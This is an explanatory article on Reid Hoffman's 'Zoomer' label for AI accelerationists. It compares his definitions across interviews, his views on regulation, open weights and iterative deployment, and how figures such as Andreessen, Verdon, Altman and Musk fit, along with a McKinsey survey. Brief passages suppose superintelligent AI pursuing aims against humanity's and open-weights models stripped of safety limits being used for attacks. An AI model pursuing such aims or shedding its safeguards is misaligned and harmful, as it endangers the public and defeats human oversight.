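# "Zoomers" in Reid Hoffman's four-way division of opinion about AI

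## The four groups and what Hoffman says about Zoomers

The American investor Reid Hoffman divides people into four groups by their opinion of artificial intelligence: Doomers, Gloomers, Zoomers and Bloomers. Zoomers expect the benefits of AI to far exceed its harms and want developers to be free to build it at full speed. The label is unrelated to the nickname for Generation Z. Hoffman counts himself a Bloomer.

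Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017 after Microsoft bought the company, and invests through the venture capital firm Greylock. He gave money to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it launched as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from that year until early 2023. He sets all this out in his book's introduction, which Rufus Griscom published in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on the day the book was released. Hoffman concedes that some readers will think these interests disqualify him, since they give him a reason to oversell AI and play down its dangers. He answers that he invests in AI because he believes it can do a great deal of good.

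Hoffman wrote the book, *Superagency*, with Greg Beato, a technology and culture writer. It came out on 28 January 2025. The two start from human agency, a person's ability to make choices and act on them, and they think most fears about AI are fundamentally fears of losing it. "Superagency" is their name for what happens when large numbers of people gain the same new ability at once and each also benefits from the others having it. Hoffman's usual example is the car, which lets its owner travel and also lets a doctor reach a patient who cannot leave the house.

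Much of Hoffman's case is historical. People once feared that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation, and that the telephone would replace visits in person. In 1961 labour experts told *Time* magazine that automation would increase the number of permanently unemployed people, but American unemployment was lower when Hoffman wrote than in 1961. He concludes that bans and pauses will not work because rival companies and countries cannot coordinate on them, and that the surest way to avoid a bad future is to steer towards a better one.

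The book opens with the four groups. The definitions below follow a November 2025 summary of the book, also titled *Superagency*, with additions from Hoffman's talks.

Doomers believe that, in the worst case, autonomous superintelligent systems whose aims conflict with human ones might destroy humanity. Hoffman says they want development to stop until someone can guarantee that every step will be safe. He defends the label as one Doomers use themselves, noting that they often quote a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

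Gloomers think talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and systemic bias. In his talks, Hoffman tends to describe them differently, as people who think AI is inevitable and will probably make society worse.

Zoomers believe that the gains and innovation from AI will greatly exceed its risks.

Bloomers believe that AI can speed up human progress, but that people must develop and deploy it carefully. They accept some regulation but put more trust in iterative deployment, which means releasing a technology to many users early and correcting it as problems appear.

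### Three claims in one label

The one-line definition of a Zoomer includes only a forecast that AI's gains will greatly exceed its risks. People who use the word usually also mean someone who wants AI built as fast as possible and wants developers to make the decisions, with few rules imposed from outside.

Someone could hold one of these views without the others. They might accept the forecast and still want to go slowly, because they think the gains will arrive anyway and a few years of care would remove some of the harms. The forecast supports speed only if delay is itself harmful. Hoffman argues that it is, but as his own view and not the Zoomers'. He imagines a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor and costing less than five dollars an hour to run, and he holds that the suffering between now and its arrival is the fault of those who could have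 built it sooner. The pace of development is also a separate question from who controls it, since a government could run a crash programme under tight state control and a developer with complete freedom could choose to take its time.

The view about who decides is clearest in a summary of Hoffman's groups by the consulting firm McKinsey. *From doom to zoom in AI* credits the four groups to his book and describes each in one line. Its line for Zoomers is that development of generative AI "should be entrusted to developers to maximize speed". This omits the forecast about AI's effects, so a person who expected AI to do a lot of damage, but feared that a rival country would develop it first, could still agree.

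Hoffman's own spoken versions vary too. On 30 January 2025, two days after the book came out, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. In the transcript, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, he gives the Zoomer view in about two sentences: technology is great, so create as much of it as possible, "as fast as you can". This version clearly expresses the preference for speed, but it reduces the forecast to general enthusiasm and doesn't weigh gains against harms. The only possible hint about who decides is the phrase "anything you can do with it", which a listener could take to mean that nothing is off limits.

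A few days earlier, Hoffman had described Zoomers in much the same way at the Wharton business school. Knowledge at Wharton reported his description as people who are excited and want to "hit the gas pedal".

Hoffman gave a much stronger version of the forecast in an early 2025 interview, Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, extending it to technology in general, without exception. He said Zoomers tend to believe that technology is "always great" and that the end result will be much better once society accelerates and fully adopts it. Asked how a tech optimist (his word for himself) differs from a tech utopian, he said the utopian is "a little bit like being a zoomer" and holds something close to "techno determinism". Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and carries society along with it, so human choices about its design or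 use make little difference.

That comparison changes what a Zoomer has to believe. By the book's definition, a Zoomer need only believe that AI's net effect will be strongly positive, and she could believe this because she expects engineers, customers and courts to fix what goes wrong. A cheerful determinist expects the good result whether or not anyone fixes anything. This is far harder to defend, and many people who expect a strongly positive net effect would reject it. Hoffman hedged the comparison ("a little bit", "almost"), and he has reason to be careful, since in the introduction to *Superagency* he grants that some might call his own outlook technological determinism, though he prefers to think of it as steering by a "techno-humanist compass". Still, he drew the same contrast when he told Fast Company Middle East that he is a Bloomer and not a Zoomer because he does not think "everything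 will just be great with technology".

He gave his fullest account in April 2025 on the podcast TechStuff (2025). He said Zoomers think AI is the most amazing thing humanity has ever done, and that the good in it "so far outstrips" whatever may go wrong that "we should just hit the accelerator". These Zoomers want speed because they expect the gains in medicine, education and productivity to far outweigh the harms, which they admit are possible. That comparison makes this account closer to the book than to the Quartz interview. Hoffman again did not say who should decide.

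| Version | Forecast | Speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, as summarised in *Superagency* | Gains greatly exceed risks | Absent | Absent |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Technology is great; no weighing of harms | As fast as possible | A hint at most |
| Quartz | Technology is always great | Hit the accelerator, adopt fully | Absent |
| TechStuff | Good far outstrips anything that may go wrong | Full acceleration, because of the forecast | Absent |
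| McKinsey | Absent | Maximum speed | Developers |

In all of the talks, Hoffman describes Zoomers as wanting speed. He doesn't say who makes the decisions, perhaps only for brevity, since "full on" acceleration leaves a regulator little to do. But the omission matters in borderline cases. Someone who wants AI built as quickly as possible under binding safety laws fits what Hoffman said on the podcast but not the fuller definition, which also includes wanting few rules.

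One likely reason for the looseness is that Zoomers are not the people Hoffman most wants to persuade. Asked on TechStuff whether he would rather convert half the Gloomers or half the Zoomers to his side, he chose the Gloomers. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), an interview published just before the book, he said he wrote it for people between sceptical and curious about AI, and for technologists, whom he wanted to treat human agency as a design goal. Some Zoomers are presumably technologists, but he did not single them out. Kirkus Reviews' *Superagency* likewise presents the book as opposing Gloomers and Doomers.

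### From "boomers" to Zoomers

At the Council on Foreign Relations, the presider, Deven Parekh, introduced Hoffman as a "boomer". Hoffman corrected him, then acknowledged that there are boomers too. The mistake was easy to make because "boomer" had been in print as the opposite of "doomer" for more than a year.

The occasion was a crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board's reasons were unclear, though one rumour was that he had pushed commercial products too fast for safety. OpenAI's president resigned in solidarity, more than 700 of its 770 employees threatened to follow, and Altman was soon back in his job. On 19 November, The Economist ran *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (2023), with a subtitle about "doomers and boomers" fighting for dominance in AI. A University of Edinburgh article,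 *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, took "doomers" to mean those who see AI as a threat and "boomers" those who see it as an opportunity, and objected that two camps were too few.

Another pair of labels was in use that same weekend. Fortune (2023) described an "accelerationist vs. doomer" tension built into OpenAI from the start, and reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology developed faster. So people who wanted faster development already had a name they had chosen. Hoffman defends "Doomer" as a word that Doomers use for themselves, but he doesn't make the same defence of "Zoomer" in any of these talks.

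Whether he invented this use of "Zoomer" is uncertain. VentureBeat covered a talk in which he previewed the idea of superagency shortly before the 2024 American election, and none of the four labels appears in its report. By 24 January 2025, four days before publication, all four were in circulation. On that date the podcast hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman (2025), in *Superagency*, listed them as four "AI religions", with Zoomers as the people who see AI as an unmitigated force for good. (David Hoffman is not the book's author.)

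Hoffman may have used a simpler, two-camp version of this division well before *Superagency*. He is the main character of journalist Gary Rivlin's 2025 book about the AI business. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, which presents the book, Hoffman described a divide between two camps in the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and "zoomers" were the camp that wanted to push ahead as fast as possible. Because this account dates from 2025, it doesn't establish when he started talking this way or whether he got the word from someone else, so there are no good grounds for crediting him with coining it.

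Hoffman's four terms add to The Economist's two by splitting the worried side into people who fear extinction and people who fear nearer harms, a distinction other writers had already made. A 2023 forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, divided the debate into Doomers, Boosters and Realists, with Realists including critics such as the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru. It also noted that which groups agree depends on the question. Doomers and Realists both fear too little regulation more than too much, but Doomers, like Boosters, expect human-level AI fairly soon, which Realists doubt. In May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* used a similar trio of doomers, AI ethicists and accelerationists.

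All of these schemes put the optimists in one group. Hoffman splits them into two, and his own place in the scheme depends on that split. He funded OpenAI early and wants AI sooner, so under The Economist's terms he would have been a boomer, which is what Parekh called him.

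## Where Zoomers and Bloomers part ways

On TechStuff, Hoffman called a Bloomer "essentially an accelerationist", as focused on the future as a Zoomer. Both want AI's benefits soon, and neither would support a pause. Hoffman argues that delay does harm, and gives the example of a medical assistant on every phone. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency* adds two examples from the book: a patient whose rare disease has no treatment yet, and a child falling behind at school who could have had an AI tutor. Shortform objects in its notes that some of this waiting has other causes. For instance, rare diseases have few patients, so clinical trials are hard to run however quickly AI finds a drug. This weakens the argument for some diseases but doesn't refute it, and a Zoomer could use the rest of it unchanged.

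The case for two labels therefore depends on what Hoffman would do differently from Zoomers. He says little about their views on particular policies, so readers have to infer those views from his descriptions and from the fuller sense of "Zoomer," in which developers make the decisions.

### Products, rules and open weights

In a TechCrunch interview republished by AI News, Hoffman said that not everything people can build is good, and he contrasted smart risk-taking with blind risk-taking. His Zoomer, who wants as much technology as possible, would presumably disagree. But the practical difference may be small. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about predatory businesses, Hoffman's example of a bad use was AI that gets more people to smoke. He would regulate that particular application, perhaps with warning labels, and forbid only very bad harm on a large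 scale. He added that he "wouldn't slow down our development of AI" while society works this out. Many people who expect AI's gains to far exceed its risks would agree with him about AI that promotes smoking.

Hoffman mostly wants regulation to follow evidence of harm. His example is seatbelts, which carmakers resisted. He thinks the government was right to insist on them because it was responding to what was happening on the roads, not to everything that someone could imagine going wrong. He described an Indian minister's plan to regulate first and innovate afterwards as one of the silliest things he had ever heard. He said innovation requires missteps, and that some will be painful.

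Hoffman makes an exception for the worst cases. In Amanpour and Company's *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025), he said the first rules should deal with criminals, terrorists, rogue states and critical large errors. Rules about lesser faults, such as a chatbot getting a fact wrong, could develop along with the technology. A Zoomer who objected only to rules made in advance would dispute this exception but accept the seatbelt law. One who wanted no outside rules at all would reject both and leave seatbelts to the carmakers.

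Hoffman also prefers rules that penalize a harmful outcome to rules that dictate a method. To keep terrorist videos off social media, for example, he would rather have a government fine platforms according to how many people see a video than order them to delay every post by fifteen minutes. The fine would be small for a single showing, larger once 10,000 people had seen the video, and larger again at 100,000. Auditors would check the figures. Companies and their engineers could decide how to avoid the fine, which a Zoomer should like, but they could not ignore the problem.

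He praised President Joe Biden's executive order on AI for similar reasons. Officials had met with the leading laboratories and pressed them on what the worst outcomes were and how to address them. The measures he liked included safety plans, monitoring of very large systems, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. When the Trump administration began undoing the order, he hoped it would keep the same measures under its own name. He expected most of the companies to continue them anyway. If he was right, a Zoomer could welcome all of the testing and object only to the government's part in it.

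The disagreement is sharper over open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. A Zoomer who thinks people should be free to do anything they can with AI would publish the weights. Hoffman calls himself a massive advocate of open-source software, and he sat on the board of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for eleven years. Anyone can read open-source code, find its flaws and make it safer. He argues that publishing weights brings little of that benefit, because looking at them doesn't explain much about how the model works. He also argues that someone who has the weights can easily adapt the model to give advice on making and delivering anthrax. He wants developers to be cautious about which models they release, without waiting until someone has died.

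In December 2026, Hoffman mentioned a possible real case when he commented on attacks that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France that October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*). He thought the attackers had probably used open-weights models stripped of their safety limits, though he said he had no inside information. France blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. The attacks fit his worry, but his guess about the models is weak evidence for it.

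### How iterative deployment should work

For most other harms, Hoffman relies on iterative deployment, a term he and Beato take from OpenAI. As Shortform describes it, a developer starts with a limited group of users and decides beforehand what would count as success or failure. People then use the system, complain about it, or find unplanned uses for it. The developer studies the results, then changes the product and releases it again, or withdraws it if it causes too much trouble.

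Hoffman also told TechCrunch that OpenAI and Anthropic listen carefully to what people want and don't want because they compete with each other. To get from feedback to regulation, he suggests that anyone with a specific concern should express it as something measurable and start measuring it. An alarming rise would be a reason to look for a remedy. He thinks this process makes a technology more capable as well as safer, and points out that cars can go faster than the first ones did partly because engineers invented better brakes, airbags and seatbelts.

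ChatGPT is the book's main example of the method, but it did not begin with a limited release. It gained a million users in its first week, with only a brief warning that it might sometimes produce incorrect information, and the public soon discovered that it made up entire legal cases. The early public release revealed this fault, but it also exposed a very large number of people to it before the developer had a fix.

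The TechCrunch interviewer doubted that feedback could steer a product as popular as ChatGPT. If one person objects to something about it and stops using it, millions of others carry on, and their use outweighs the objection. Hoffman replied that no developer can satisfy everyone. Some people might want no car to go faster than 20 miles an hour, but society need not do as they ask. He argued that feedback matters in aggregate, so a complaint carries more weight when other people start making it too.

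This is a fair answer to complaints that many users share. It is much less comforting for a small group that suffers serious harm, since the overall result can still be favourable. A developer might still listen to them out of decency or fear of bad press, but the number of satisfied users gives it no reason to.

The interviewer then asked about harms that users can't see. Hoffman said he wrote the book partly so that people would discuss concerns about society as well as their own experience. His example was the fear that AI will make people give up control of their decisions. He said that people try ChatGPT and don't find this happening to them, and that if very few people do, that is a "quasi-argument" against the fear. But users' reports are poor evidence against harms they don't notice, since someone who slowly stops checking a chatbot's answers may still feel entirely in control.

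Hoffman's proposal for measurement and audits gives him a better answer, because an auditor can look for harms that no user has reported. But somebody has to require the audits, since a company has little reason to volunteer for one that might embarrass it. A Zoomer would probably reject iterative deployment with compulsory audits. Without that requirement, iterative deployment is close to what a Zoomer would do anyway, which is to release early, watch the users and improve the product.

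Social media is an awkward precedent for the version without audits. Shortform's notes point out that platforms competing for advertising revenue learned from their users that upsetting and controversial material held attention, and supplied more of it. They had plenty of feedback and used it to keep people on the site. Hoffman himself now cites social media's effect on children's mental health as a real harm from new technology.

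The method also depends on being able to undo mistakes. A company can correct or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Hoffman's caution about open weights is therefore consistent with the rest of his position, even though publishing them would give people the widest possible access. The need to undo mistakes also explains why he wants early rules against terrorism and attacks on the power grid, since the first evidence of a problem there could be a catastrophe.

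### Does AI lower the total risk?

Some people want to stop or slow AI because it might cause human extinction, a mistake that nobody could correct. On TechStuff, Hoffman answered that existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin, should be judged together, as a portfolio. He can't guarantee to these critics that nobody will build a killer robot, and he accepts that AI adds a new existential risk. But humanity already faces others, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and he thinks AI might reduce several of them. It is the only way he can think of to fight large-scale pandemics, whether natural or man-made, and it could help astronomers spot a dangerous asteroid early enough to act. He concludes that AI lowers total existential risk.

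The conclusion follows only if AI removes more risk than it adds. Hoffman gave no probabilities on the podcast for the risk removed or the risk added. This table uses invented probabilities of an existential catastrophe over the next century to show how the argument works.

| Source of risk | No AI | AI, if it is fairly safe | AI, if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, pandemics and everything else | 6% | 4% | 4% |
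| AI itself | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Total, roughly | 6% | 5% | 9% |

In both AI columns, AI removes two percentage points of other risk. Hoffman is right if AI itself adds one point and wrong if it adds five, and the break-even point is about two. AI also can't remove more risk than the other dangers pose. If those dangers total 6%, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% will not change her mind however good it is at stopping pandemics. Hoffman and a Doomer therefore disagree mostly about the size of the AI risk, which the portfolio argument does not help settle.

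The other risks might not fall either, so the 4% in the table could just as well be 7%. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may help someone else design a pathogen, and Hoffman's anthrax example assumes models can give this kind of help.

Even if AI lowers the total risk, building it faster isn't necessarily better. The table compares a world with AI to a world without it, whereas many people who want to slow down are comparing AI now with AI a few years later. In the fairly safe column, AI removes two points of other risk over a century, or about 0.02 points a year if the benefit is spread evenly, so a five-year delay would add about 0.1 points. If researchers used those five years to cut the risk from AI itself from 1% to 0.8%, that would remove 0.2 points, and the total would fall by about 0.1 points. Hoffman could reply that less careful countries would use the five years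 to catch up, or that the delay would lead to many deaths, though not to extinction. Both are serious replies, but they are separate arguments that the portfolio argument doesn't establish.

He said that people should still try to minimise the killer-robot risk and keep talking about it. He also said that anyone, optimists included, who claims to know exactly what AI will be like in five years is "nuts". That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that total risk goes down, which depends on how AI turns out over a much longer period.

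### A Zoomer in milder words?

Some critics think the two groups differ mostly in tone. The Kirkus review of *Superagency* says the book promotes permissionless innovation, the principle that developers may build and release products without prior approval, with rules added once harms are seen. The reviewer also thinks Hoffman and Beato want to persuade readers that regulating the industry is undemocratic and holds back progress. *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, an essay from Future of Being Human, reverses the book's subtitle to ask what could possibly go wrong as people remove the guardrails from AI.

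The charge is largely accurate about Hoffman's default position, since the seatbelt story is an example of permissionless innovation. The book's wording on regulation is also lukewarm. A November 2025 summary of *Superagency* quotes it as describing Bloomers as "not unconditionally opposed to government regulation", which a fair number of Zoomers could also say of themselves. But the charge leaves out his exceptions for catastrophic misuse and open weights, where he doesn't want to wait for harm to occur.

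Mike Elgan's October 2025 column for Computerworld leaves even less room for a Bloomer because it has only two sides, zoomers and doomers. Elgan thinks both are wrong because AI will have a mix of good and bad effects. According to Briefly's *Who's right*, which summarises the column, one of its examples of optimism is Bill Gates's prediction that everyone will have excellent medical advice and tutoring from AI within a decade. Hoffman makes almost the same prediction, so he would presumably count as a zoomer under this division, despite his concessions about risk.

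His best defence is a more recent essay, *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, September 2026), in which he argues against both "extreme accelerationists" and "extreme decelerationists". Identifying the accelerationists with his Zoomers is an inference, but the wording supports it. He says they want to build "whatever we can, as fast as we can", which is very close to how he described Zoomers at the Council on Foreign Relations. He also says they admit that AI carries risks and that some people will lose their livelihoods, but think the benefits justify this. That matches the Zoomers of TechStuff better than the ones he described to Quartz, who think technology is always great.

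Hoffman illustrates the disagreement with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The accelerationists want to build them everywhere at once and treat permits and local objections as obstacles. They deny that data centres contribute to rising electricity bills, though Hoffman blames data centres for a 20% increase in places like New Jersey. The decelerationists want moratoria, which he thinks would cost communities tax revenue and jobs and could send the computers to a country with no interest in American security. He wants local governments to negotiate in public and let the community decide whether to accept a data centre and on what terms. He thinks people are right to refuse if a company asks for a thirty-year tax break and a non-disclosure agreement and leaves local customers to pay for the new power lines.

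This is prior approval, and a Zoomer who wants developers to make the decisions could not accept it. But it applies to buildings, and a town's power to turn down a data centre doesn't determine who may release a model. On models, Hoffman calls existential risk "genuine" and applauds a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinate governments' safety requirements. This goes well beyond Hoffman's position in early 2025, when he rejected the case for slowing down and wanted companies to have a safety plan they could explain if asked.

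Less than three months later, Hoffman sounded closer to his earlier position. At a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, he said people often hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but it won't. Lichtenberg took this to mean that Hoffman still doesn't want anyone to slow down. Asked about the wave of cyberattacks he expects in 2027, Hoffman wanted to put more computing power and effort into defence rather than stop AI development in that field.

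Someone can doubt that a slower pace improves anyone's forecasts and still want evaluators to have time to test a model before its developer builds a stronger one. Hoffman did not make that distinction in the remarks Lichtenberg reported, however, and his instinct on pace goes back to at least December 2023, when *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) described him as seeing AI's risks as mere speed bumps. His applause for Amodei is so far the main evidence that he would want AI developed at a different pace than a Zoomer would. There is better evidence that he would let other people, including a town's residents, refuse what a developer wants to build.

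## Which people and how many workers fit the description

Hoffman names no Zoomers on TechStuff or in the book's introduction as Griscom published it. He and Beato also discussed the four groups for about five minutes in *Greg Beato on superagency, AI, and the cognitive industrial revolution* (2025), an episode of Hoffman's podcast Possible, but the show notes give no example of a Zoomer. The introduction contrasts Hoffman's "techno-humanist compass" with "some immutable manifesto". This could be a dig at the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* fifteen months earlier, but Hoffman doesn't mention him.

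Oz Woloshyn, the host of TechStuff, brought up Andreessen in his interview with Hoffman. He suggested that Andreessen, if shown the four groups and asked why he had supported Donald Trump, might say he was scared of Gloomers and Doomers being in charge. Hoffman called this "partially true". He agreed that the Democrats had been hostile to new technology, and said the Biden administration had attacked the cryptocurrency industry when it could have set rules for it. His answer was about why some investors changed parties, and neither man called Andreessen a Zoomer. Hoffman also talked about Peter Thiel, an investor he has argued with since they were students at Stanford, but didn't give him an AI label either.

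Others have classified people less carefully. The Emergent Data newsletter article *Zoomer?* calls Sam Altman a Zoomer. Doom or Bloom, a 2026 website, places public figures on a line by how they think AI will change the future, and puts Andreessen closer to the "bloom" end than Altman or Elon Musk. The site has no category for Zoomers, so an optimist who wants strict rules could appear next to one who wants none.

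Hoffman does not list the Zoomers, so the best test is how well each candidate fits the fuller definition, which makes claims about AI's likely effects, how fast to develop it and who decides.

### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen fits the description best. His manifesto, as quoted by 404 Media, calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and argues for speed because "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He adds that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but people kept it from existing. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he denounced efforts to regulate technology with a brashness Silicon Valley had not heard for years.

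Andreessen's accusation of murder connects his forecast to his demand for speed, because someone who expects AI to save many lives has a strong reason not to wait if delay kills people. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI down in science and medicine. Hoffman's argument about the medical assistant on every phone also counts only the deaths from delay, so this part of the manifesto doesn't separate a Zoomer from a Bloomer.

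Andreessen doesn't seem to have softened. In a clip played on *The Accelerationists* (2025), a November episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he said that technology has on balance been a force for good and that people should accelerate it as much as they can, "and then you deal with the issues as they arise". On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay, under the heading "Perennial". He admits that issues will arise, so he isn't quite the determinist Hoffman described to Quartz. Unlike Hoffman, though, he mentioned no exception for catastrophic misuse in the clip.

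Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company and posts online as Beff Jezos, co-founded effective accelerationism, the movement Andreessen had endorsed with his "E/acc!" post. One of Verdon's slogans is "accelerate or die". He meant the movement to oppose effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. He told The Last Invention that around 2021 and 2022 he saw pessimism spreading through society and the AI laboratories, and decided to spread optimism in response.

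Verdon clearly shares the Zoomers' forecast and wants AI developed quickly. He expects AI to provide excellent tutors and doctors for everyone, and he thinks people underestimate the rewards because they can't picture exponential growth. But he thinks this future depends on what people do. He believes in "hyperstition", the theory that an idea about the future becomes more likely to come true when enough people believe it and act on it. If he is right, a pessimistic society could lose the benefits.

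Verdon's view of who should decide is close to the Zoomer position but not identical to it, since he trusts competition more than he trusts any particular developer. He blames excessive regulation for the cost of housing, medicine and education, and he thinks frightened people hand too much power to central institutions. Yet he is glad that some people work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he thinks it already gets a good amount of money. He also accepts that society needs "some legislation", though he considers markets far better at aligning incentives. He doesn't expect developers to keep full control of AI, and he compares them to the people who set interest rates, who can influence an economy but can't run it.

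Some accelerationists fit the description much less closely. The same episode features Alex Williams, a British academic from a socialist wing of accelerationism, who wants machines to take over dull and dangerous work. This group is in a hurry because the people doing those jobs are suffering now. Its members could share a Zoomer's forecast and impatience, but as socialists they presumably would not want private companies to make the decisions.

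### The Trump administration

The Trump administration has consistently favored speed, as Zoomers do. It is still an odd fit for the label, because Zoomers want few outside rules and governments make them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later signed a replacement meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance argued for deregulation and, as Woloshyn put it, for not letting safety concerns get in the way of deployment. Hoffman admitted to some discomfort, because he had been telling Europeans much the same thing about regulation. He objected instead to Vance's dismissive treatment of allies.

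*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back. It also encouraged developers to release open weights, which Hoffman thinks is dangerous for some models. But the plan also called for the government to evaluate leading models for national security risks and enforce export controls on chips more strictly. In the same month, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order uses the government's purchasing power to influence what models say, so it does not leave everything to developers. Hoffman had already complained on TechStuff that the administration treated "woke AI" as the most important issue in the field.

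David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's AI adviser, reacted to Altman's dismissal in 2023 by demanding that founders and investors replace OpenAI's board, according to Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Sacks also wanted the non-profit to become an ordinary company, which would have removed an internal check on OpenAI's developers rather than a government rule. The Last Invention reported that Trump and Vance have both embraced some of Verdon's ideas, but did not specify which.

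Hoffman came closest to naming a Zoomer in his September 2026 essay. Right after describing the case for extreme acceleration, he wrote that Trump had downplayed warnings about AI's risks and calls to slow its development, on the grounds that America must not lose its lead over China. Hoffman didn't use the word "Zoomer", and the reason he attributed to Trump isn't a Zoomer's, because a president worried about China could want maximum speed even if he expected AI to do as much harm as good.

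The administration fits the description well on speed and partly on who decides. Whether it shares the forecast is harder to judge, because the race with China would explain most of its policy even if it didn't.

### Altman and Musk

Emergent Data's evidence that Altman is a Zoomer is his answer to a reporter who asked how OpenAI would make money. He said the company would ask its AI to find a way to generate a return for investors. This shows great confidence in what AI will be able to do, but it does not address harms, speed or rules. Lichtenberg's 2023 article associated him with the accelerationists on similarly thin grounds, a remark that AI would be like the computer in *Star Trek*.

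The Last Invention explained Altman's hurry differently, grouping him with Musk and Dario Amodei. All three accept that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, could threaten humanity's existence, and they have concluded that the best protection is to build a safe version before someone else builds a dangerous one. Zoomers, by contrast, want speed because they consider the danger small compared with the gains.

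By late 2026 Altman was not asking for AI development at full speed. In his September essay, Hoffman welcomed Altman's agreement that it needs pacing and independent evaluators. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A Zoomer could not support such limits. But Altman still wants laboratories to have a large part in setting them, so his position has changed less on who decides than on speed.

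Musk's reputation has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He incorporated xAI, his own AI laboratory, the same month. That November, Lichtenberg described him as the surprising leader of the "doomers". By 2026, Doom or Bloom placed him closer to "bloom" than it placed Altman.

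A generous explanation is that Musk sincerely wanted a pause but expected his rivals to refuse, and wanted his own laboratory if the race continued. A cynical one is that a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. Both fit his public conduct, but they lead to different labels. Hoffman, an investor in two of xAI's competitors, called the company a "complete train wreck", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*. That is a judgement of xAI's performance and doesn't show whether Musk is a Zoomer.

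For these reasons it is safer to apply the word to statements than to people. "Accelerate as much as you can and deal with the issues as they arise" is a Zoomer's policy whoever proposes it, and anyone can compare it with the definition. Calling Musk a Zoomer requires deciding which year to judge him by and whether his letter counts for more than his company. Amodei is just as hard to classify, because The Last Invention put him among the people racing ahead less than a year before he called for slower development. Hoffman accepted the word "accelerationist" for Bloomers in April 2025, but by November the podcast's presenter was telling listeners that Hoffman doesn't like that label.

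### McKinsey's 20 percent

A survey avoids some of these difficulties because everyone responds to the same statements at about the same time. McKinsey surveyed 3,002 US employees in October and November 2024 and sorted them into Hoffman's four groups for its January 2025 report, *Superagency in the workplace*. McKinsey's *US employee sentiment on gen AI, by archetype* gives each group's statement and its share of the employees. The numbers of people below are calculated from those shares.

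| Group | Statement about generative AI, paraphrased | Share | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | It will not align with human values, however people deploy it | 4% | 120 |
| Gloomers | Close monitoring and control matter above all | 37% | 1,110 |
| Bloomers | Development should be iterative and use a wide range of inputs | 39% | 1,170 |
| Zoomers | Developers should be in charge of development, to maximise speed | 20% | 600 |

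In a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 20% would be about 1.5 percentage points. The statements are a bigger problem than the sample size.

McKinsey left the forecast out of its Zoomer statement but asked separately whether generative AI would bring a net benefit within five years. It reported that Zoomers generally scored highest and Doomers lowest on this and five other measures, including familiarity with the technology and plans to use it more. Trust in developers and optimism about AI therefore seem to go together. But a net benefit could be small, while Hoffman's Zoomers expect gains that far exceed the harms. Some of the 600 presumably expect only modest gains, so the share of employees who hold all three views may well be below 20%.

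The share of Zoomers could also be higher, because the statements don't exclude each other. Someone can want developers to move as fast as possible and also think they should work iteratively. The four shares add up to 100%, so everyone in the results belongs to exactly one group, and a Zoomer who also favored iteration could have been counted as a Bloomer. Hoffman himself wants audits and early rules against terrorism, so he might have hesitated between the Bloomer and Gloomer statements.

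The figures also don't show that Zoomers outnumber Doomers by five to one, because the Doomer statement rules out any safe way of deploying generative AI. A person who thought AI had a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, and wanted a pause for that reason, could reject that statement and choose close monitoring and control, and McKinsey would have counted her as a Gloomer.

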